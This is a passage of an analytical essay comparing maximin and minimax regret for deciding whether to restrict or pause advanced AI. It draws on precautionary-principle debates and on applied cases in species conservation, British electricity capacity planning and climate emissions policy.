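The case for some building is stronger when building is the only way to learn whether AI is dangerous (dependent learning). Suppose we would learn nothing by waiting, but a small trial system would reveal the danger. If AI is dangerous, the trial itself has a 4% chance of causing extinction. Ignoring its other downsides, the trial is worth 10 if AI is safe and −4 if it is dangerous. With a 5% probability of danger, the trial's expected value is 9.3 and its largest regret is 4. The trial is now better than building at full scale or never building, whether we maximize expected value or minimize the largest regret.

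Testing a small system first only works if it reveals how a large one would behave. If people had to build something nearly as powerful as the final system, the trial might be nearly as dangerous. Once the trial's chance of causing extinction exceeds 10%, minimax regret again selects never building. Fisher and Hanemann made a related criticism of Freeman's model, which assumed that any amount of development would produce all the relevant information. They argued that the right amount of development depends on how much information each further step brings.

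### Three models of pacing

Economists have recently modelled how a regulator should pace a dangerous technology when nobody is sure what a company will learn or how quickly. Three of these models differ in their assumptions about learning, but all three are designed to find worst-case guarantees, and none uses minimax regret.

*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) models a company that learns whether its technology is beneficial or harmful only by developing it. Development is irreversible, just as people who have learned to build bombs will always know how. The company and the regulator initially assign the same probability to the technology being beneficial, but the company prefers at least as much development as the regulator does, and the regulator cannot see what the company discovers. The regulator therefore chooses the taxes, subsidies or limits that give the best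 worst-case result across all the ways the company might learn. This applies maximin to the learning process, but the regulator still assigns an ordinary probability to the technology being harmful.

A fixed fee and a hard cap on development, with no further tax below the cap, provide this guarantee. The company can then respond freely to bad news. If it becomes pessimistic enough to stop, the more cautious regulator would want to stop too. At the cap, the company must stop no matter how optimistic it has become.

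The cap protects against false confidence. As long as no disaster happens, the company may become slightly more confident that development is safe, enough to continue but not enough to persuade a regulator who saw the same evidence. Under many policies without a hard cap, such as a tax that rises steadily with development, this can lead to arbitrarily bad results. But the cap also stops a company with excellent evidence of safety, because the regulator can't reliably distinguish that company from one that is only slightly optimistic.

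In this basic model, the company learns only by building, so it learns nothing during a pause. Koh and Sanguanmoo say that a permanent cap would be a tragedy of a different kind. In an extension, the regulator also learns, and adjusts the cap as its beliefs change. They also find that their main results hardly change if information arrives with time as well as through building.

Their later paper, *Technology Speed Limits*, focuses on both kinds of learning. Scaling up and waiting both provide information, but scaling up may irreversibly spread a dangerous technology, while waiting delays the benefits. The regulator again seeks the best worst-case guarantee, this time over the company's preferences as well as its learning. The solution is a cap on how far the technology may scale up in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. The regulator sets the cap by working out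 the path it would choose if it controlled the technology directly.

A company may go slower than the limit so that it can stop if bad news arrives. When it does, society does at least as well as it would have with the regulator in control. Of the policies with this guarantee, the speed limit is the only one the regulator would never have reason to abandon partway through. The result still holds if waiting gives people time to develop protections, such as safety research or new laws.

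Despite this case for restraint, *Technology Speed Limits* describes a 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments as premature in hindsight. The paper reasons that more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and that scaling has taught people a great deal. What people learned is relevant, but the lack of harm is weaker evidence because, in the 2024 model, a run without disasters can make a company too confident.

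Learning during a pause is central to the model of risk ceilings and deadlines by Gan, in which a company can use the time for safety research. Risk comes both from running a system, which is dangerous for as long as it operates, and from advancing to a more capable one. A pause stops the advances, but the existing system keeps running. If the company afterwards resumes the same path at the same pace, each month of a short pause reduces the total risk by about

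mA − w,

where m is the fraction of later risk that a month's research removes, A is the risk still ahead and w is the monthly risk from the existing system. Gan measures risk as cumulative hazard, on which scale a 75% probability of catastrophe corresponds to 1.386. At the start of the 18-month scenario, a month of pausing removes 0.117 of this total. From about month 16, pausing makes things worse, because the existing system is already very dangerous and little of the risk remains ahead.

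If research produces no useful knowledge, m is zero and each month of pausing adds w to the risk, unless computing power keeps growing during the pause. In that case, the company can afterwards move through the dangerous stages faster and spend less time exposed to them. In the scenario, a 12-month pause at the start then lowers the probability of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points, even if the research is useless. This assumes that the risk of advancing rises only in proportion to speed. If it rises faster, moving faster after a pause could add to the danger.

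The regulator can keep both promises, about monthly risk and about delay, with a policy that devotes all computing power to safety research for a year and then follows the original development path a year late. By then computing power has grown so much that development needs only an eighth of it, and safety research can use the rest. This policy keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as the scenario assumes. At 69%, the probability of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% in the main scenario at full speed. Customers receive no services for the first two and a half years and lose 13% of the value of five years' services.

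Gan also considers whether a company should first build stronger systems and then pause to study them. If research becomes three times as productive over the scenario and half of the early knowledge becomes obsolete, the best time to begin a 12-month pause moves from the start to about month 9. The later pause leaves a 27% probability of catastrophe, compared with 30% for an immediate one. On these figures, pausing early adds little risk, even if a regulator expects to learn more from stronger systems.

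## How is the argument related to the precautionary principle?

Irreversible damage also triggers the precautionary principle, which people often sum up as "better safe than sorry". The principle spread through environmental treaties from the 1980s onward, and Bengio and others now use it to argue for limits on AI. It has many versions, and minimax regret supports some better than others.

### Weak and strong versions

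In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that when the environment faces serious or irreversible harm, they should not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to delay cost-effective precautions. This is a weak version of the precautionary principle because it rules out one excuse for inaction without specifying how much anyone should do.

A stronger version came out of the 1998 Wingspread conference, where about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists met to define the principle. According to their statement, people should take precautions against threats to health or the environment even before science has fully established cause and effect, and whoever wants to carry out the risky activity should bear the burden of proof. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* quotes both versions as standard examples.

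Justifying the Rio text doesn't require a worst-case rule, because a regulator who maximises expected value also acts without certainty. In the basic AI table, for example, a probability of danger above 10% was enough to favour restriction. The philosopher Daniel Steel takes the text to mean something stronger, that regulators should use decision rules that still give useful answers under uncertainty. On that reading, the Rio principle counts against standard cost-benefit analysis when there are no probabilities to put into it, but it doesn't settle whether to use maximin or minimax regret instead.

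Both minimax regret and maximin can support the Wingspread duty to take precautions, at least in cases like the basic AI table, where both select restriction. In that table, minimax regret selects restriction as long as the dangerous state remains, so people who want to proceed must produce evidence that rules it out. But suppose the worst AI could do were a recoverable accident that cost 15 instead of 100. The largest regret from proceeding would then be 5, while the largest regret from restricting would still be 10, so minimax regret would select proceeding until opponents ruled out the state in which AI is safe. Minimax regret therefore places the burden of proof on whoever favours the option with the larger possible regret, while the Wingspread statement always places it on the innovator. Maximin is closer to Wingspread, since it would restrict AI even in the case of the recoverable accident.

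Another argument for making developers prove safety doesn't depend on worst cases. A company has a reason to study its product if it must show that the product is safe, but may prefer not to study it if the product is presumed safe until someone proves otherwise.

Other philosophers treat precaution as a rule about evidence. Scientists usually try hardest to avoid false positives, such as announcing a link between a chemical and a disease when there is none. Regulators may have more reason to fear false negatives, such as approving a chemical that turns out to be deadly. In the AI table, restricting a safe technology is a false positive, and proceeding with a dangerous one is a false negative. Minimax regret favours risking a false positive when a false negative would be worse.

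The philosopher Martin Peterson formulated a very strict version of the precautionary principle, which rules out any option that has a non-zero probability of a sufficiently bad outcome. That would rule out building advanced AI. It would also rule out restricting AI if humanity might die out for some other reason, which would leave no options.

### Gardiner's conditions

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended a more moderate version in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). He asks the reader to choose between two options without knowing any probabilities. Option A leads to either $100 or being shot, and option B leads to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Maximin selects B, which seems sensible.

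Maximin is less convincing when the worst outcomes are nearly equal. If one option is worth 7 or 6 and another is worth 15 or 5, maximin selects the first and gives up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. Gardiner therefore recommends maximin only under three conditions, which he takes from the political philosopher John Rawls:

1. Knowledge of the probabilities is impossible or extremely insecure.
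2. The choosers care little for what they might gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.

Gardiner adds that the outcomes must be realistic. He gives buying insurance as an everyday example of a choice that fits his principle. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that this principle doesn't match people's intuitions, even in the standard environmental cases, and that a handful of precautionary practices from navigation match them better.

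Advanced AI fits the condition about probabilities fairly well. In *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context*, Sunstein asks whether the probability that AI will do horrific harm within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and he doubts that anyone has a basis for answering. Surveys of AI researchers produce estimates, but Gardiner's condition allows for insecure ones. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, objects to the condition itself, arguing that policymakers who approve or ban a technology act as if its dangers had some probability, whether or not they state one. The paper therefore calls for government agencies to make better estimates instead of going without.

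Extinction is clearly an unacceptable outcome. But Gardiner's argument also requires the cautious option to guarantee an acceptable minimum, and restricting AI may not do that. Humanity could still die out in a pandemic, perhaps one that AI would have helped to stop. Phillips-Robins raises a similar problem about pandemic policy. No policy completely eliminates the worst case, so precaution amounts to little more than the advice to "Do something!"

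Gardiner's condition is also harder to apply to gradual harm. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh uses the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive risks, which are abrupt events that cause extinction or an unrecoverable decline, and accumulative risks, which build up over time. If the danger builds up over many releases of AI systems, there may be no single release with an unacceptable outcome, and Gardiner's condition would have to apply to the whole course of development.

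The hardest condition to meet is caring little about the gains given up. Sunstein points out that eliminating AI's worst cases would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. Gardiner thought climate policy met this condition because the world economy could manage the cost of stabilising emissions. Sunstein finds even the climate claim implausible, since rapid cuts would raise energy prices and probably increase poverty and unemployment. A permanent ban on advanced AI would be even harder to describe as a small sacrifice.

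Jonathan Aldred interprets the condition differently. On his account, people care little for possible gains when some outcomes are so bad that no gain could outweigh them. AI might meet this condition, because no medical advance would make up for the death of everyone. But humanity would then have to refuse any benefit that carried a realistic risk of extinction. Phillips-Robins notes that individuals do accept some risk of death for other things they value, and doubts that extinction should count as infinitely bad.

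Advocates of caution could instead ask for a temporary pause, which is closer to meeting the condition than a permanent ban, as long as people learn something from the pause. In the earlier example, waiting ten years reduced the benefit by 2 units, and never building AI reduced it by 10.

The requirement that outcomes be realistic is a plausibility threshold. Hopster lists other names for it, including the philosopher Henry Shue's "anti-paranoia requirement". Sunstein finds the requirement puzzling, because anyone who can dismiss an outcome as unrealistic must know something about its probability. Phillips-Robins argues further that people who need probabilities to set the threshold might as well use them in a cost-benefit analysis.

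David Resnik, who defends his own version of the precautionary principle, distinguishes a threat's plausibility from its probability. He would judge plausibility by criteria such as coherence, explanatory power, analogy and precedent, and he accepts that a plausible threat may be extremely unlikely. Extinction caused by AI has no precedent, so people who consider it plausible have to rely on other support, such as an analogy with how humans became dominant through intelligence.

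### What changes when regret replaces maximin

In *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, Stewart (2025) lists both maximin and minimax regret as forms of precaution. In 1993 the economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke argued that minimax regret expresses precaution better, because it gives some weight to the benefits that precautions sacrifice. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson replied in 1997 that taking precautions means avoiding the worst outcome, so maximin is the right rule.

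Hansson's example is a dying lake. Adding iron acetate might save it, but the lake might also recover untreated or die whatever anyone does. The chemical harms animals that drink the water. Hansson values that harm at −5 and the death of the lake at −12.

| Option | Treatment saves the lake | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway | Worst value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 | −17 | 5 |
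| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 | −12 | 7 |

Under maximin, people should leave the lake alone, because the worst outcome is to poison the animals and still lose the lake. Minimax regret favors treating it, since the largest possible mistake is failing to save a lake that they could have saved. As with the asteroid that nobody could deflect, maximin rejects a measure that might prevent the disaster because the disaster might be unavoidable.

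Replacing maximin with minimax regret also changes Gardiner's condition about gains. Suppose option A offered $10 million instead of $100, with the same possibility of being shot. Most people would care a lot about the money, so the condition would fail and Gardiner's principle would no longer recommend B. Minimax regret would still select B for anyone who thinks being shot is a bigger loss than missing out on almost $10 million.

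The same comparison applies to AI. If extinction is a loss of 100 and AI's benefits are worth 40, people clearly care about those benefits, but restricting AI still has the smaller maximum regret, 40 compared with 60. If the benefits are worth 60, the figures are reversed and the rule selects proceeding. The choice now depends on whether the gains are more than half of the loss from extinction, rather than on whether people care about them.

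Gardiner's version of the precautionary principle doesn't need the numerical values that calculating regret requires, but someone still has to judge which gains are small and which outcomes are unacceptable.

Chisholm and Clarke showed that minimax regret can favour precautions even when nobody knows whether they will work, if the damage they might prevent is large enough. They preferred "dual purpose" measures, which do some good even if they fail in their main aim. Tighter security at AI companies might be an example, since it would help keep out thieves even if AI turned out to be safe. Such a benefit reduces the regret of taking an unnecessary precaution.

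Minimax regret is less helpful for choosing between precautions. Suppose governments can afford only one of two safety programmes, and each would prevent extinction in a state where the other would fail. Both programmes then have a regret close to the whole value of humanity's future, so only small differences in cost separate them. Phillips-Robins's complaint that policymakers can't tell from precaution which measure to take applies here too.

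### Sunstein's objections to maximin

Sunstein discusses four objections to using maximin when probabilities are missing, starting with the weakest.

The weakest objection is that the argument is trivial. If people can remove a possible catastrophe for $1, they should obviously pay, with or without Rawls's or Gardiner's reasoning. Real precautions are usually expensive, and then the condition about gains fails. This objection has little force against minimax regret, which also gives answers when precautions are expensive. Sunstein imagines a technology that might bring net benefits of $2 billion a year or net losses of $10 million. Regulators should ban it under maximin but allow it under minimax regret, since a mistaken ban could cost $2 billion and a mistaken approval only $10 million. Sunstein also thinks regulators might reasonably allow it.

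Another objection is that only someone infinitely averse to risk would follow maximin, an argument economists originally made against Rawls. Sunstein illustrates it with an option that almost certainly brings great wealth but has a 0.0001% chance of a terrible outcome. The alternative brings an outcome that is either very bad or just short of terrible. Maximin selects the alternative, which seems absurd. Sunstein answers that the example supplies probabilities, while maximin is meant for cases without them. Minimax regret does not need this defence, because it selects the first option even when the probabilities are unknown. Missing out on great wealth is a much larger regret than ending up with a terrible outcome instead of a very bad one.

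Sunstein concedes that the objection has some force if people know that the probability of disaster lies within a low range, such as 0.02% to 0.05%. Maximin still requires them to eliminate the danger, and so does minimax regret if they ignore the range and extinction is more than twice as bad as losing AI's benefits.

A third group of critics denies that Knightian uncertainty exists. The economist Milton Friedman, following Savage, held that we may treat people as if they gave every event a numerical probability. Sunstein agrees that choices can reveal such numbers, but doubts that the numbers are always worth acting on. He notes that an observer could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers. The critics' objection applies to minimax regret as much as to maximin, because people with reliable probabilities for every state have little reason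 to use either.

Precaution could be justified without either rule. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that risk-avoidance, which means giving extra weight to worse outcomes even when their probabilities are known, is a better basis for the precautionary principle than discomfort with unknown probabilities. This supports caution in general, but it doesn't justify a rule that ignores probabilities altogether.

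The objection that Sunstein considers strongest is that pure Knightian uncertainty is rare. Regulators can often say at least that a probability lies within some range. This limits the use of minimax regret in its simplest form, but the rule can take a range into account. Treat each probability in the range as a separate state, and use the expected value of each option in that state. With the usual figures of 10 for AI's benefits and 100 for extinction, the results are:

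| Probability that AI is dangerous | Largest regret of proceeding | Largest regret of restricting | Maximin selects | Minimax regret selects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 5% | 0 | 9 | Proceed | Proceed |
| 2% to 15% | 5 | 8 | Restrict | Proceed |
| 2% to 30% | 20 | 8 | Restrict | Restrict |

Maximin's choice depends only on the top of the range, while minimax regret's depends on both ends. In this example, minimax regret selects restriction when the midpoint of the range is above 10%. If the defensible range is 1% to 5%, neither rule supports restricting AI, unless extinction is a larger loss than the example assumes.

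Sunstein also worries that a society could end up in poverty if it paid to eliminate every possible catastrophe. Minimax regret gives inconsistent advice when there are many uncertain threats. Suppose there are ten separate threats, any of which could cause extinction, and each costs 10 to remove. If people consider one threat at a time, the rule favors removing it, because the regret of an unnecessary precaution is 10 and the regret of leaving a real threat in place is 90. If they consider all ten together, the rule favors removing none, because the largest regret is then 90, compared with at least 100 for removing some or all of them.

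Despite these objections, Sunstein thinks maximin sometimes makes sense. To decide when, he recommends asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what people would lose by avoiding it, including possible "miracles" from new technology. This is close to comparing regrets. He considers strong protective measures reasonable when the probability of a real catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and AI is one of his examples.

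Gardiner applied his principle to genetically modified crops, and the philosopher Jon Elster applied maximin to nuclear power. Sunstein thinks both examples now look out of date. That is a reason to check whether the supposed worst case for AI is realistic, though it doesn't show that worst-case reasoning is wrong for AI.

### Do states already have a legal duty to act?

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that international law already requires governments to address the risk of extinction from AI. Their argument relies on legal obligation, not a theory of rational choice, so it would apply even to a government that rejected both maximin and minimax regret.

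Druzin and colleagues start from the Rio Declaration's statement of the precautionary principle. They argue that AI poses a threat of serious or irreversible damage, because many leading experts fear it could cause extinction, and that disagreement among scientists is therefore no excuse for delay. The declaration is about the environment, but later treaties and court decisions have applied precaution to chemicals, biotechnology and food safety. They conclude that the principle also covers dangerous technologies such as AI.

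A stronger form of the precautionary principle makes action a duty rather than only permitting it. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea linked precaution to due diligence, the obligation of states to take appropriate steps to prevent harm. It held that this obligation applies even when evidence is insufficient, provided there are "plausible indications of potential risks". In an earlier case about a British nuclear plant, the tribunal had said that prudence and caution required Ireland and the United Kingdom to cooperate over the risks.

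Finally, Druzin and colleagues turn to the right to life, partly because human rights courts and committees already have the power to hear complaints. The United Nations Human Rights Committee says that states must respond to reasonably foreseeable threats to life, even if nobody dies. It has considered threats that rising seas could pose in 10 to 15 years, and it explicitly endorses a precautionary approach to environmental damage. Human rights law doesn't bind AI companies directly, but it can require governments to regulate them. It can also hold a government responsible for harm that activities on its territory cause abroad.

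Critics of AI regulation object that its costs are certain and the danger is speculative. Druzin and colleagues reply that the Rio Declaration calls for "cost-effective" measures, which is different from requiring a cost-benefit analysis. Cost-effectiveness means finding the cheapest way to reach a chosen level of safety, without settling whether that level is worth the cost.

In the earlier example of safety rules and a ban, the right policy depends on the level of risk governments choose as their target. The safety rules are the cost-effective choice if governments accept a 5% chance of extinction in the case where AI proves dangerous, but only the ban is sufficient if they accept no chance. The legal argument doesn't specify which target to choose, whereas minimax regret doesn't need a separate target.

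Druzin and colleagues cite Sunstein's 2005 book *Laws of Fear* in support, because in it he accepts a large margin of safety against catastrophes whose probability nobody can determine. But he also argues in the book that strong versions of the precautionary principle are paralysing. In his later article on Knightian uncertainty, he asks regulators to compare costs and benefits at least roughly before they follow maximin.

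The argument about the right to life also compares costs and benefits only in the case where AI is dangerous. Druzin and colleagues say that no scientific, medical or defence goal could justify developing AI if humanity lost control of it and died out as a result. Almost everyone would agree, but the argument leaves out what people would lose by restricting AI if it is safe.

The principle's legal status is also uncertain. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge a continuing debate over whether precaution is a general principle of international law. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel found that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as one, and some scholars think it applies only to the environment. Shifting the burden of proof to developers has even less support. In 2010 the International Court of Justice declined to shift the burden in a dispute over pulp mills on the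 Uruguay River. Druzin and colleagues favour shifting it for AI but concede that this lacks sufficient international backing.

Human rights law is not settled either. In a case about police protection, the European Court of Human Rights required a "real and immediate risk" to life, which is a much stricter standard than a plausible future danger. The decisions that support precaution mostly concern pollution, climate change, industrial hazards and public health. Druzin and colleagues extend them to AI by analogy and acknowledge that the human rights system has not yet addressed AI as an existential risk.

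A court might accept the whole argument and still not require governments to restrict AI very much. States have some freedom to choose how they protect life, and Druzin and colleagues do not specify what form regulation should take. A government could claim to have met its duty by licensing and supervising AI companies while letting them keep building more capable systems.

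## What has the rule recommended for climate, species loss and energy planning?

By the 1970s, economists were using worst-case rules to argue about the extinction of animals and plants. Planners have since calculated minimax regret for power stations and greenhouse gas emissions. They all had to fill in the table with actual options, scenarios and costs.

### Saving a species

The economist S. V. Ciriacy-Wantrup proposed a safe minimum standard of conservation, which means keeping enough members of a species, and enough habitat, for it to survive. An obscure plant may one day provide a drug or a gene for a better crop, but nobody can tell in advance which species will prove useful, and extinction is irreversible.

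Bishop (1977), in *The Economics of Endangered Species*, applied the idea to the California condor, a vulture of which about 50 remained. Its last major nesting area was a promising place to drill for oil. Bishop estimated that leaving the oil and other resources alone would cost at most about $3 million a year, or perhaps 1% of what Americans spent on chewing gum. He did not try to estimate what the condor might be worth in the distant future, because he thought nobody could.

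Advocates of the standard treated the choice as a game against nature, as Wald had done in statistics, and applied maximin. Bishop pointed out that anyone who followed maximin strictly would pay $299,999,999 to avoid a possible loss of $300 million. He thought that far too cautious, since people take chances all the time, and he endorsed a proviso that society should save the species unless the cost is unacceptably large. Bishop (1978), in *Endangered Species and Uncertainty*, treats what counts as unacceptably large as a question of fairness between generations. The proviso makes the standard usable, but it doesn't follow from maximin, so somebody has to set the limit separately.

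As in the argument for restricting AI, minimax regret recommends preventing a possible loss only if the loss would be more than twice the cost of preventing it. If a species will turn out to be worth either $300 million or nothing, the rule recommends saving it as long as that costs less than $150 million. It would recommend saving the condor at a cost of $3 million a year if the bird might be worth more than $6 million a year.

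### One extinction, two games

In 1991 Bishop himself helped undermine the original justification. In *Endangered species and the safe minimum standard*, Ready and Bishop described two equally plausible games against nature. Maximin recommends preserving the species in one and letting it die out in the other, so they concluded that game theory could not justify the standard.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. In an insurance game, people know that a plant contains the cure for a disease, but not whether the disease will ever break out. In a lottery game, the disease has already broken out, but nobody knows whether the plant contains the cure. Saving the plant costs 10 and the uncured disease costs 100.

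| Game | Option | Plant proves useful | Plant proves useless | Worst value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | Save the plant | −10 | −10 | −10 | 10 |
| Insurance | Let it die out | −100 | 0 | −100 | 90 |
| Lottery | Save the plant | −10 | −110 | −110 | 10 |
| Lottery | Let it die out | −100 | −100 | −100 | 90 |

Under maximin, people should save the plant in the insurance game. In the lottery game they should let it die out, because the worst outcome is paying to save the plant and suffering the disease anyway.

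*Uncertainty, risk aversion, and the game theoretic foundations of the safe minimum* (Palmini, 1999) used minimax regret to repair the argument. Palmini objected that maximin ignores how much is lost by choosing wrongly and breaks Milnor's axiom of bonus invariance, under which a bonus or penalty that people get in some state whatever they do should not affect their choice. In the table, the lottery game is the insurance game with a penalty of 100 added to both options when the plant proves useless. The penalty cancels out when regrets are calculated, so minimax regret favours preservation in both games.

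This is the closest precedent for the regret argument about AI. Adding the "doomed whatever we do" state, in which no option could prevent disaster, reversed maximin's advice about AI in the same way. Palmini also concluded that minimax regret moves the burden of argument from conservationists to developers, but that the standard is not absolute, because it depends on the benefits society gives up. If saving the plant cost more than 50, for example, the rule would recommend letting it die out.

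Palmini's repair settles which rule gives consistent advice, but economists still disagree enormously about how much a species might be worth. Bishop and Scott, in *The Safe Minimum Standard of Conservation and Environmental Economics*, discuss a 1996 estimate by Simpson and Craft that one additional species is worth about $33,000 for drug research. On the same basis, losing a quarter of all species would cost $111 billion, or about 0.01% of projected world output. If $33,000 were the most that a species could be worth, minimax regret would favour spending no more than $16,500 to save one, and saving the condor would cost far more than that.

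Bishop and Scott reply that the estimate covers only drugs, leaving out crops, energy and ecosystem functions. It also assumes that one drug can easily replace another. They say they would not want to comfort an AIDS patient by pointing out that aspirin at least helps with some symptoms. Finally, the estimate discounts future costs and benefits by 3% a year, so a dollar lost a century from now counts as about five cents.

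They don't offer a larger figure. In their view, people deciding about species may not know all the possible states, a condition they call "nescience", and without a list of states nobody can calculate a maximum regret. They suggest using the standard as a "soft constraint", meaning that analysts work out what full protection would cost and society then decides whether to pay.

### Keeping the lights on

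Electricity planners have a more tractable problem. Each year the operator of Great Britain's electricity system recommends how much generating capacity to secure for a future winter. If it recommends too little, homes and businesses may lose power, and if it recommends too much, customers pay for power stations they don't need. The operator chooses the amount by minimax regret, which British planners call Least Worst Regret.

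*Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, by Anderson and Zachary, examines the 2015 recommendation, which was for the winter of 2019–20. The options were different amounts of capacity. The states were 19 scenarios: five main ones about how the electricity system and demand would develop, and 14 variations, such as a colder winter or less renewable power. In each scenario the cost of an option was

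£17,000 × expected unmet demand in megawatt-hours + £49,000 × capacity in megawatts.

The amount with the smallest maximum regret was 47.8 gigawatts.

Planners have practical reasons for preferring regret to maximin. Some costs depend on the scenario but not on the decision. If many homes switch to hydrogen heating, for example, someone will have to build a hydrogen network however many power stations there are. Such costs are hard to estimate and can dominate a maximin calculation, but they cancel out in a regret calculation. A fixed procedure that needs no probabilities also helps officials avoid suspicion of favouring particular firms.

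Anderson and Zachary's main criticism is that only two of the 19 scenarios mattered, the ones with the highest and lowest costs. As capacity rises, the regret of securing too little falls in the highest-cost scenario, while the regret of securing too much grows in the lowest-cost one. The recommended amount is where the two regrets are equal. The planners could have changed or removed the other 17 scenarios without affecting the answer, as long as none became more extreme than those two.

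This also holds beyond the 2015 data. Anderson and Zachary prove that if planners choose n quantities that can vary continuously, and the cost curves are well behaved, at most n + 1 scenarios determine the result, so at most two do when there is a single quantity. The limit doesn't apply to yes-or-no decisions, and they give an example with three projects in which removing any one of five scenarios changes the choice.

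Planners who avoid assigning probabilities therefore still have to judge which extreme scenarios to include, and that judgment may be just as arbitrary. The operator checked its scenarios thoroughly in 2017, and that year's recommendation held up. But in 2021 a government-appointed expert panel was still concerned about how extreme the two decisive scenarios were. Anderson and Zachary suggest grouping each variation with its main scenario and treating it as no more probable than that scenario. This uses a little information about probability and lets more of the scenarios affect the answer.

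They also find that the rule can treat a set of projects differently from each project alone. Suppose a network upgrade costs 3 if demand stays low, while going without it costs 4 if demand rises. The rule recommends the upgrade. But given two identical upgrades, it recommends only one, because the largest regret is 4 with one, 6 with both and 8 with neither. The earlier example of ten extinction threats was a more extreme version of this problem.

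### How fast to cut emissions

Climate policy involves much larger losses and longer periods. Researchers have many models of how the climate responds to emissions and how warming affects the economy, but no agreed way to decide which is right. They often average the models, which implicitly gives each one a weight.

*Addressing Partial Identification in Climate Modeling and Policy Analysis* (Manski, Sanstad and DeCanio, 2021) proposed using minimax regret instead. It compared six policies in six climate models. Each policy was the best one if a particular model was correct.

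*Minimax-Regret Climate Policy With Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting* (DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad, 2022) added uncertainty about the discount rate. It combined the six climate models with seven discount rates, from 1% to 7% a year, to make 42 states. The options were to do nothing or to adopt the policy that was best for one of the states.

Under all nine combinations of assumptions about the cost of cutting emissions and the damage from warming, the rule selected a policy designed for a 2% discount rate. In seven of the nine, the policy kept peak warming below 2°C relative to 1900–10 in all six climate models. The highest peak, 2.7°C, occurred when cutting emissions was most expensive and warming did the least damage.

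The rule favours a low discount rate because neglecting the distant future can be very costly. In one example, if 5% is the right rate, doing nothing costs 0.79% of the value of all future world output, compared with 0.51% under the best policy. If 1% is right, doing nothing costs 42%, compared with 3.5% under the best policy.

The choice between a discount rate of 1% and one of 5% is partly an ethical question about how much people should sacrifice for later generations. DeCanio and colleagues defend including the discount rate in the table because minimax regret then limits how far the policy falls short by anyone's standards. This resembles Savage's use of the rule for groups whose members disagree. But the recommended policy still depends on which discount rates are in the table. DeCanio and colleagues left out a rate of zero because the calculation then has no solution, and a lowest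 rate of 0.5% would probably have led to faster emissions cuts.

Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) made the largest recent comparison, in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*. Their 100 states combine five projections of population, economic growth and emissions, two climate models, two dates at which large-scale removal of carbon dioxide from the air becomes possible, and five estimates of the damage from warming. They found the emissions path with the highest expected welfare for each state, then tested all 100 paths in all 100 states. They used ordinary probabilities within each state where these were available, and used regret only to compare paths across states.

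| Path | Reaches net-zero emissions |
|---|---|
| Smallest maximum regret | 2050 |
| Smallest average regret | 2050 |
| Highest expected welfare, all states equally likely | Nearly 30 years later |

The path with the smallest maximum regret is faster than most. About 80% of the candidates reach net zero only after 2050, and the fastest reaches it in 2040. Peak warming on the path with the smallest maximum regret averages 2.2°C above pre-industrial levels and ranges from 1.8°C to 2.6°C depending on the state. Across all paths and states, peak warming averages 2.6°C and goes as high as 5°C. The path with the smallest average regret is almost the same until 2050, but its emissions become net negative several decades later.

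According to Rennels and colleagues, the cuts are faster because emitting too much carbon causes more regret than emitting too little. Emitting about 500 billion tonnes too much causes four times as much regret on average as emitting the same amount too little, and the largest regret is about 15 times as high.

However, at least part of the 30-year gap comes from differences in the options considered rather than from aversion to regret. Minimising average regret is the same as maximising average welfare, because the best attainable welfare in each state is a fixed number. The second and third paths in the table would therefore be identical if they came from the same set of options. They differ because Rennels and colleagues chose the second from the 100 candidates but calculated the third without that restriction. Among the 100 candidates, someone who considered all the states equally likely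 and maximised expected welfare would also choose net zero in 2050.

A few states again have a large influence. The highest regrets come mostly from one of the five damage estimates, in which warming slows economic growth and the losses build up over the years. In the other four, warming reduces output in a given year without lasting effects. Extending the growth estimate to 2300 initially produced absurd results, with cold countries such as Mongolia and Finland gaining thousands of times their normal output. Rennels and colleagues therefore capped each country's gains at 500% of its output, while losses could not exceed 100%. They did not include climate tipping points as a separate source of uncertainty, and their paths don't change as people learn more.

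### Which of these conditions hold for AI?

In the electricity and climate studies, minimax regret did not select the most cautious option. The electricity operator secured less capacity than would have been best in the most demanding scenario, and the climate rule selected neither the lowest discount rate nor the fastest path. Planners could compromise because they had many intermediate options, which let them accept a little more regret in one scenario to reduce it in another. AI policy can also include intermediate options, such as the safety rules that did better than a complete ban in an earlier example, but a table with only "proceed" and "restrict" omits them.

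Planners could also calculate the worst losses in these studies. British planners put a price on each megawatt-hour of unmet demand, and no country in the climate study could lose more than its whole output in a year. The argument for restricting AI is based on the assumption that extinction is a finite loss, but there is no accepted figure for it. Any figure would depend heavily on the discount rate. At 7%, losing a fixed yearly sum forever is about twice as bad as losing it for the next ten years. At 1%, it is more than ten times as bad, and at zero the permanent loss has no limit. A low rate therefore strengthens the case for a ten-year pause. It strengthens the case for a permanent ban much less, because the benefits given up would also last forever.

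The models behind the AI figures are also weaker, because there are no past cases of extinction caused by AI to test them against. Models like Gan's rely on forecasters' judgments instead. Electricity planners can check their models against each new winter, and climate researchers can test theirs against measured temperatures, although nobody has observed the economic effects of extreme warming.

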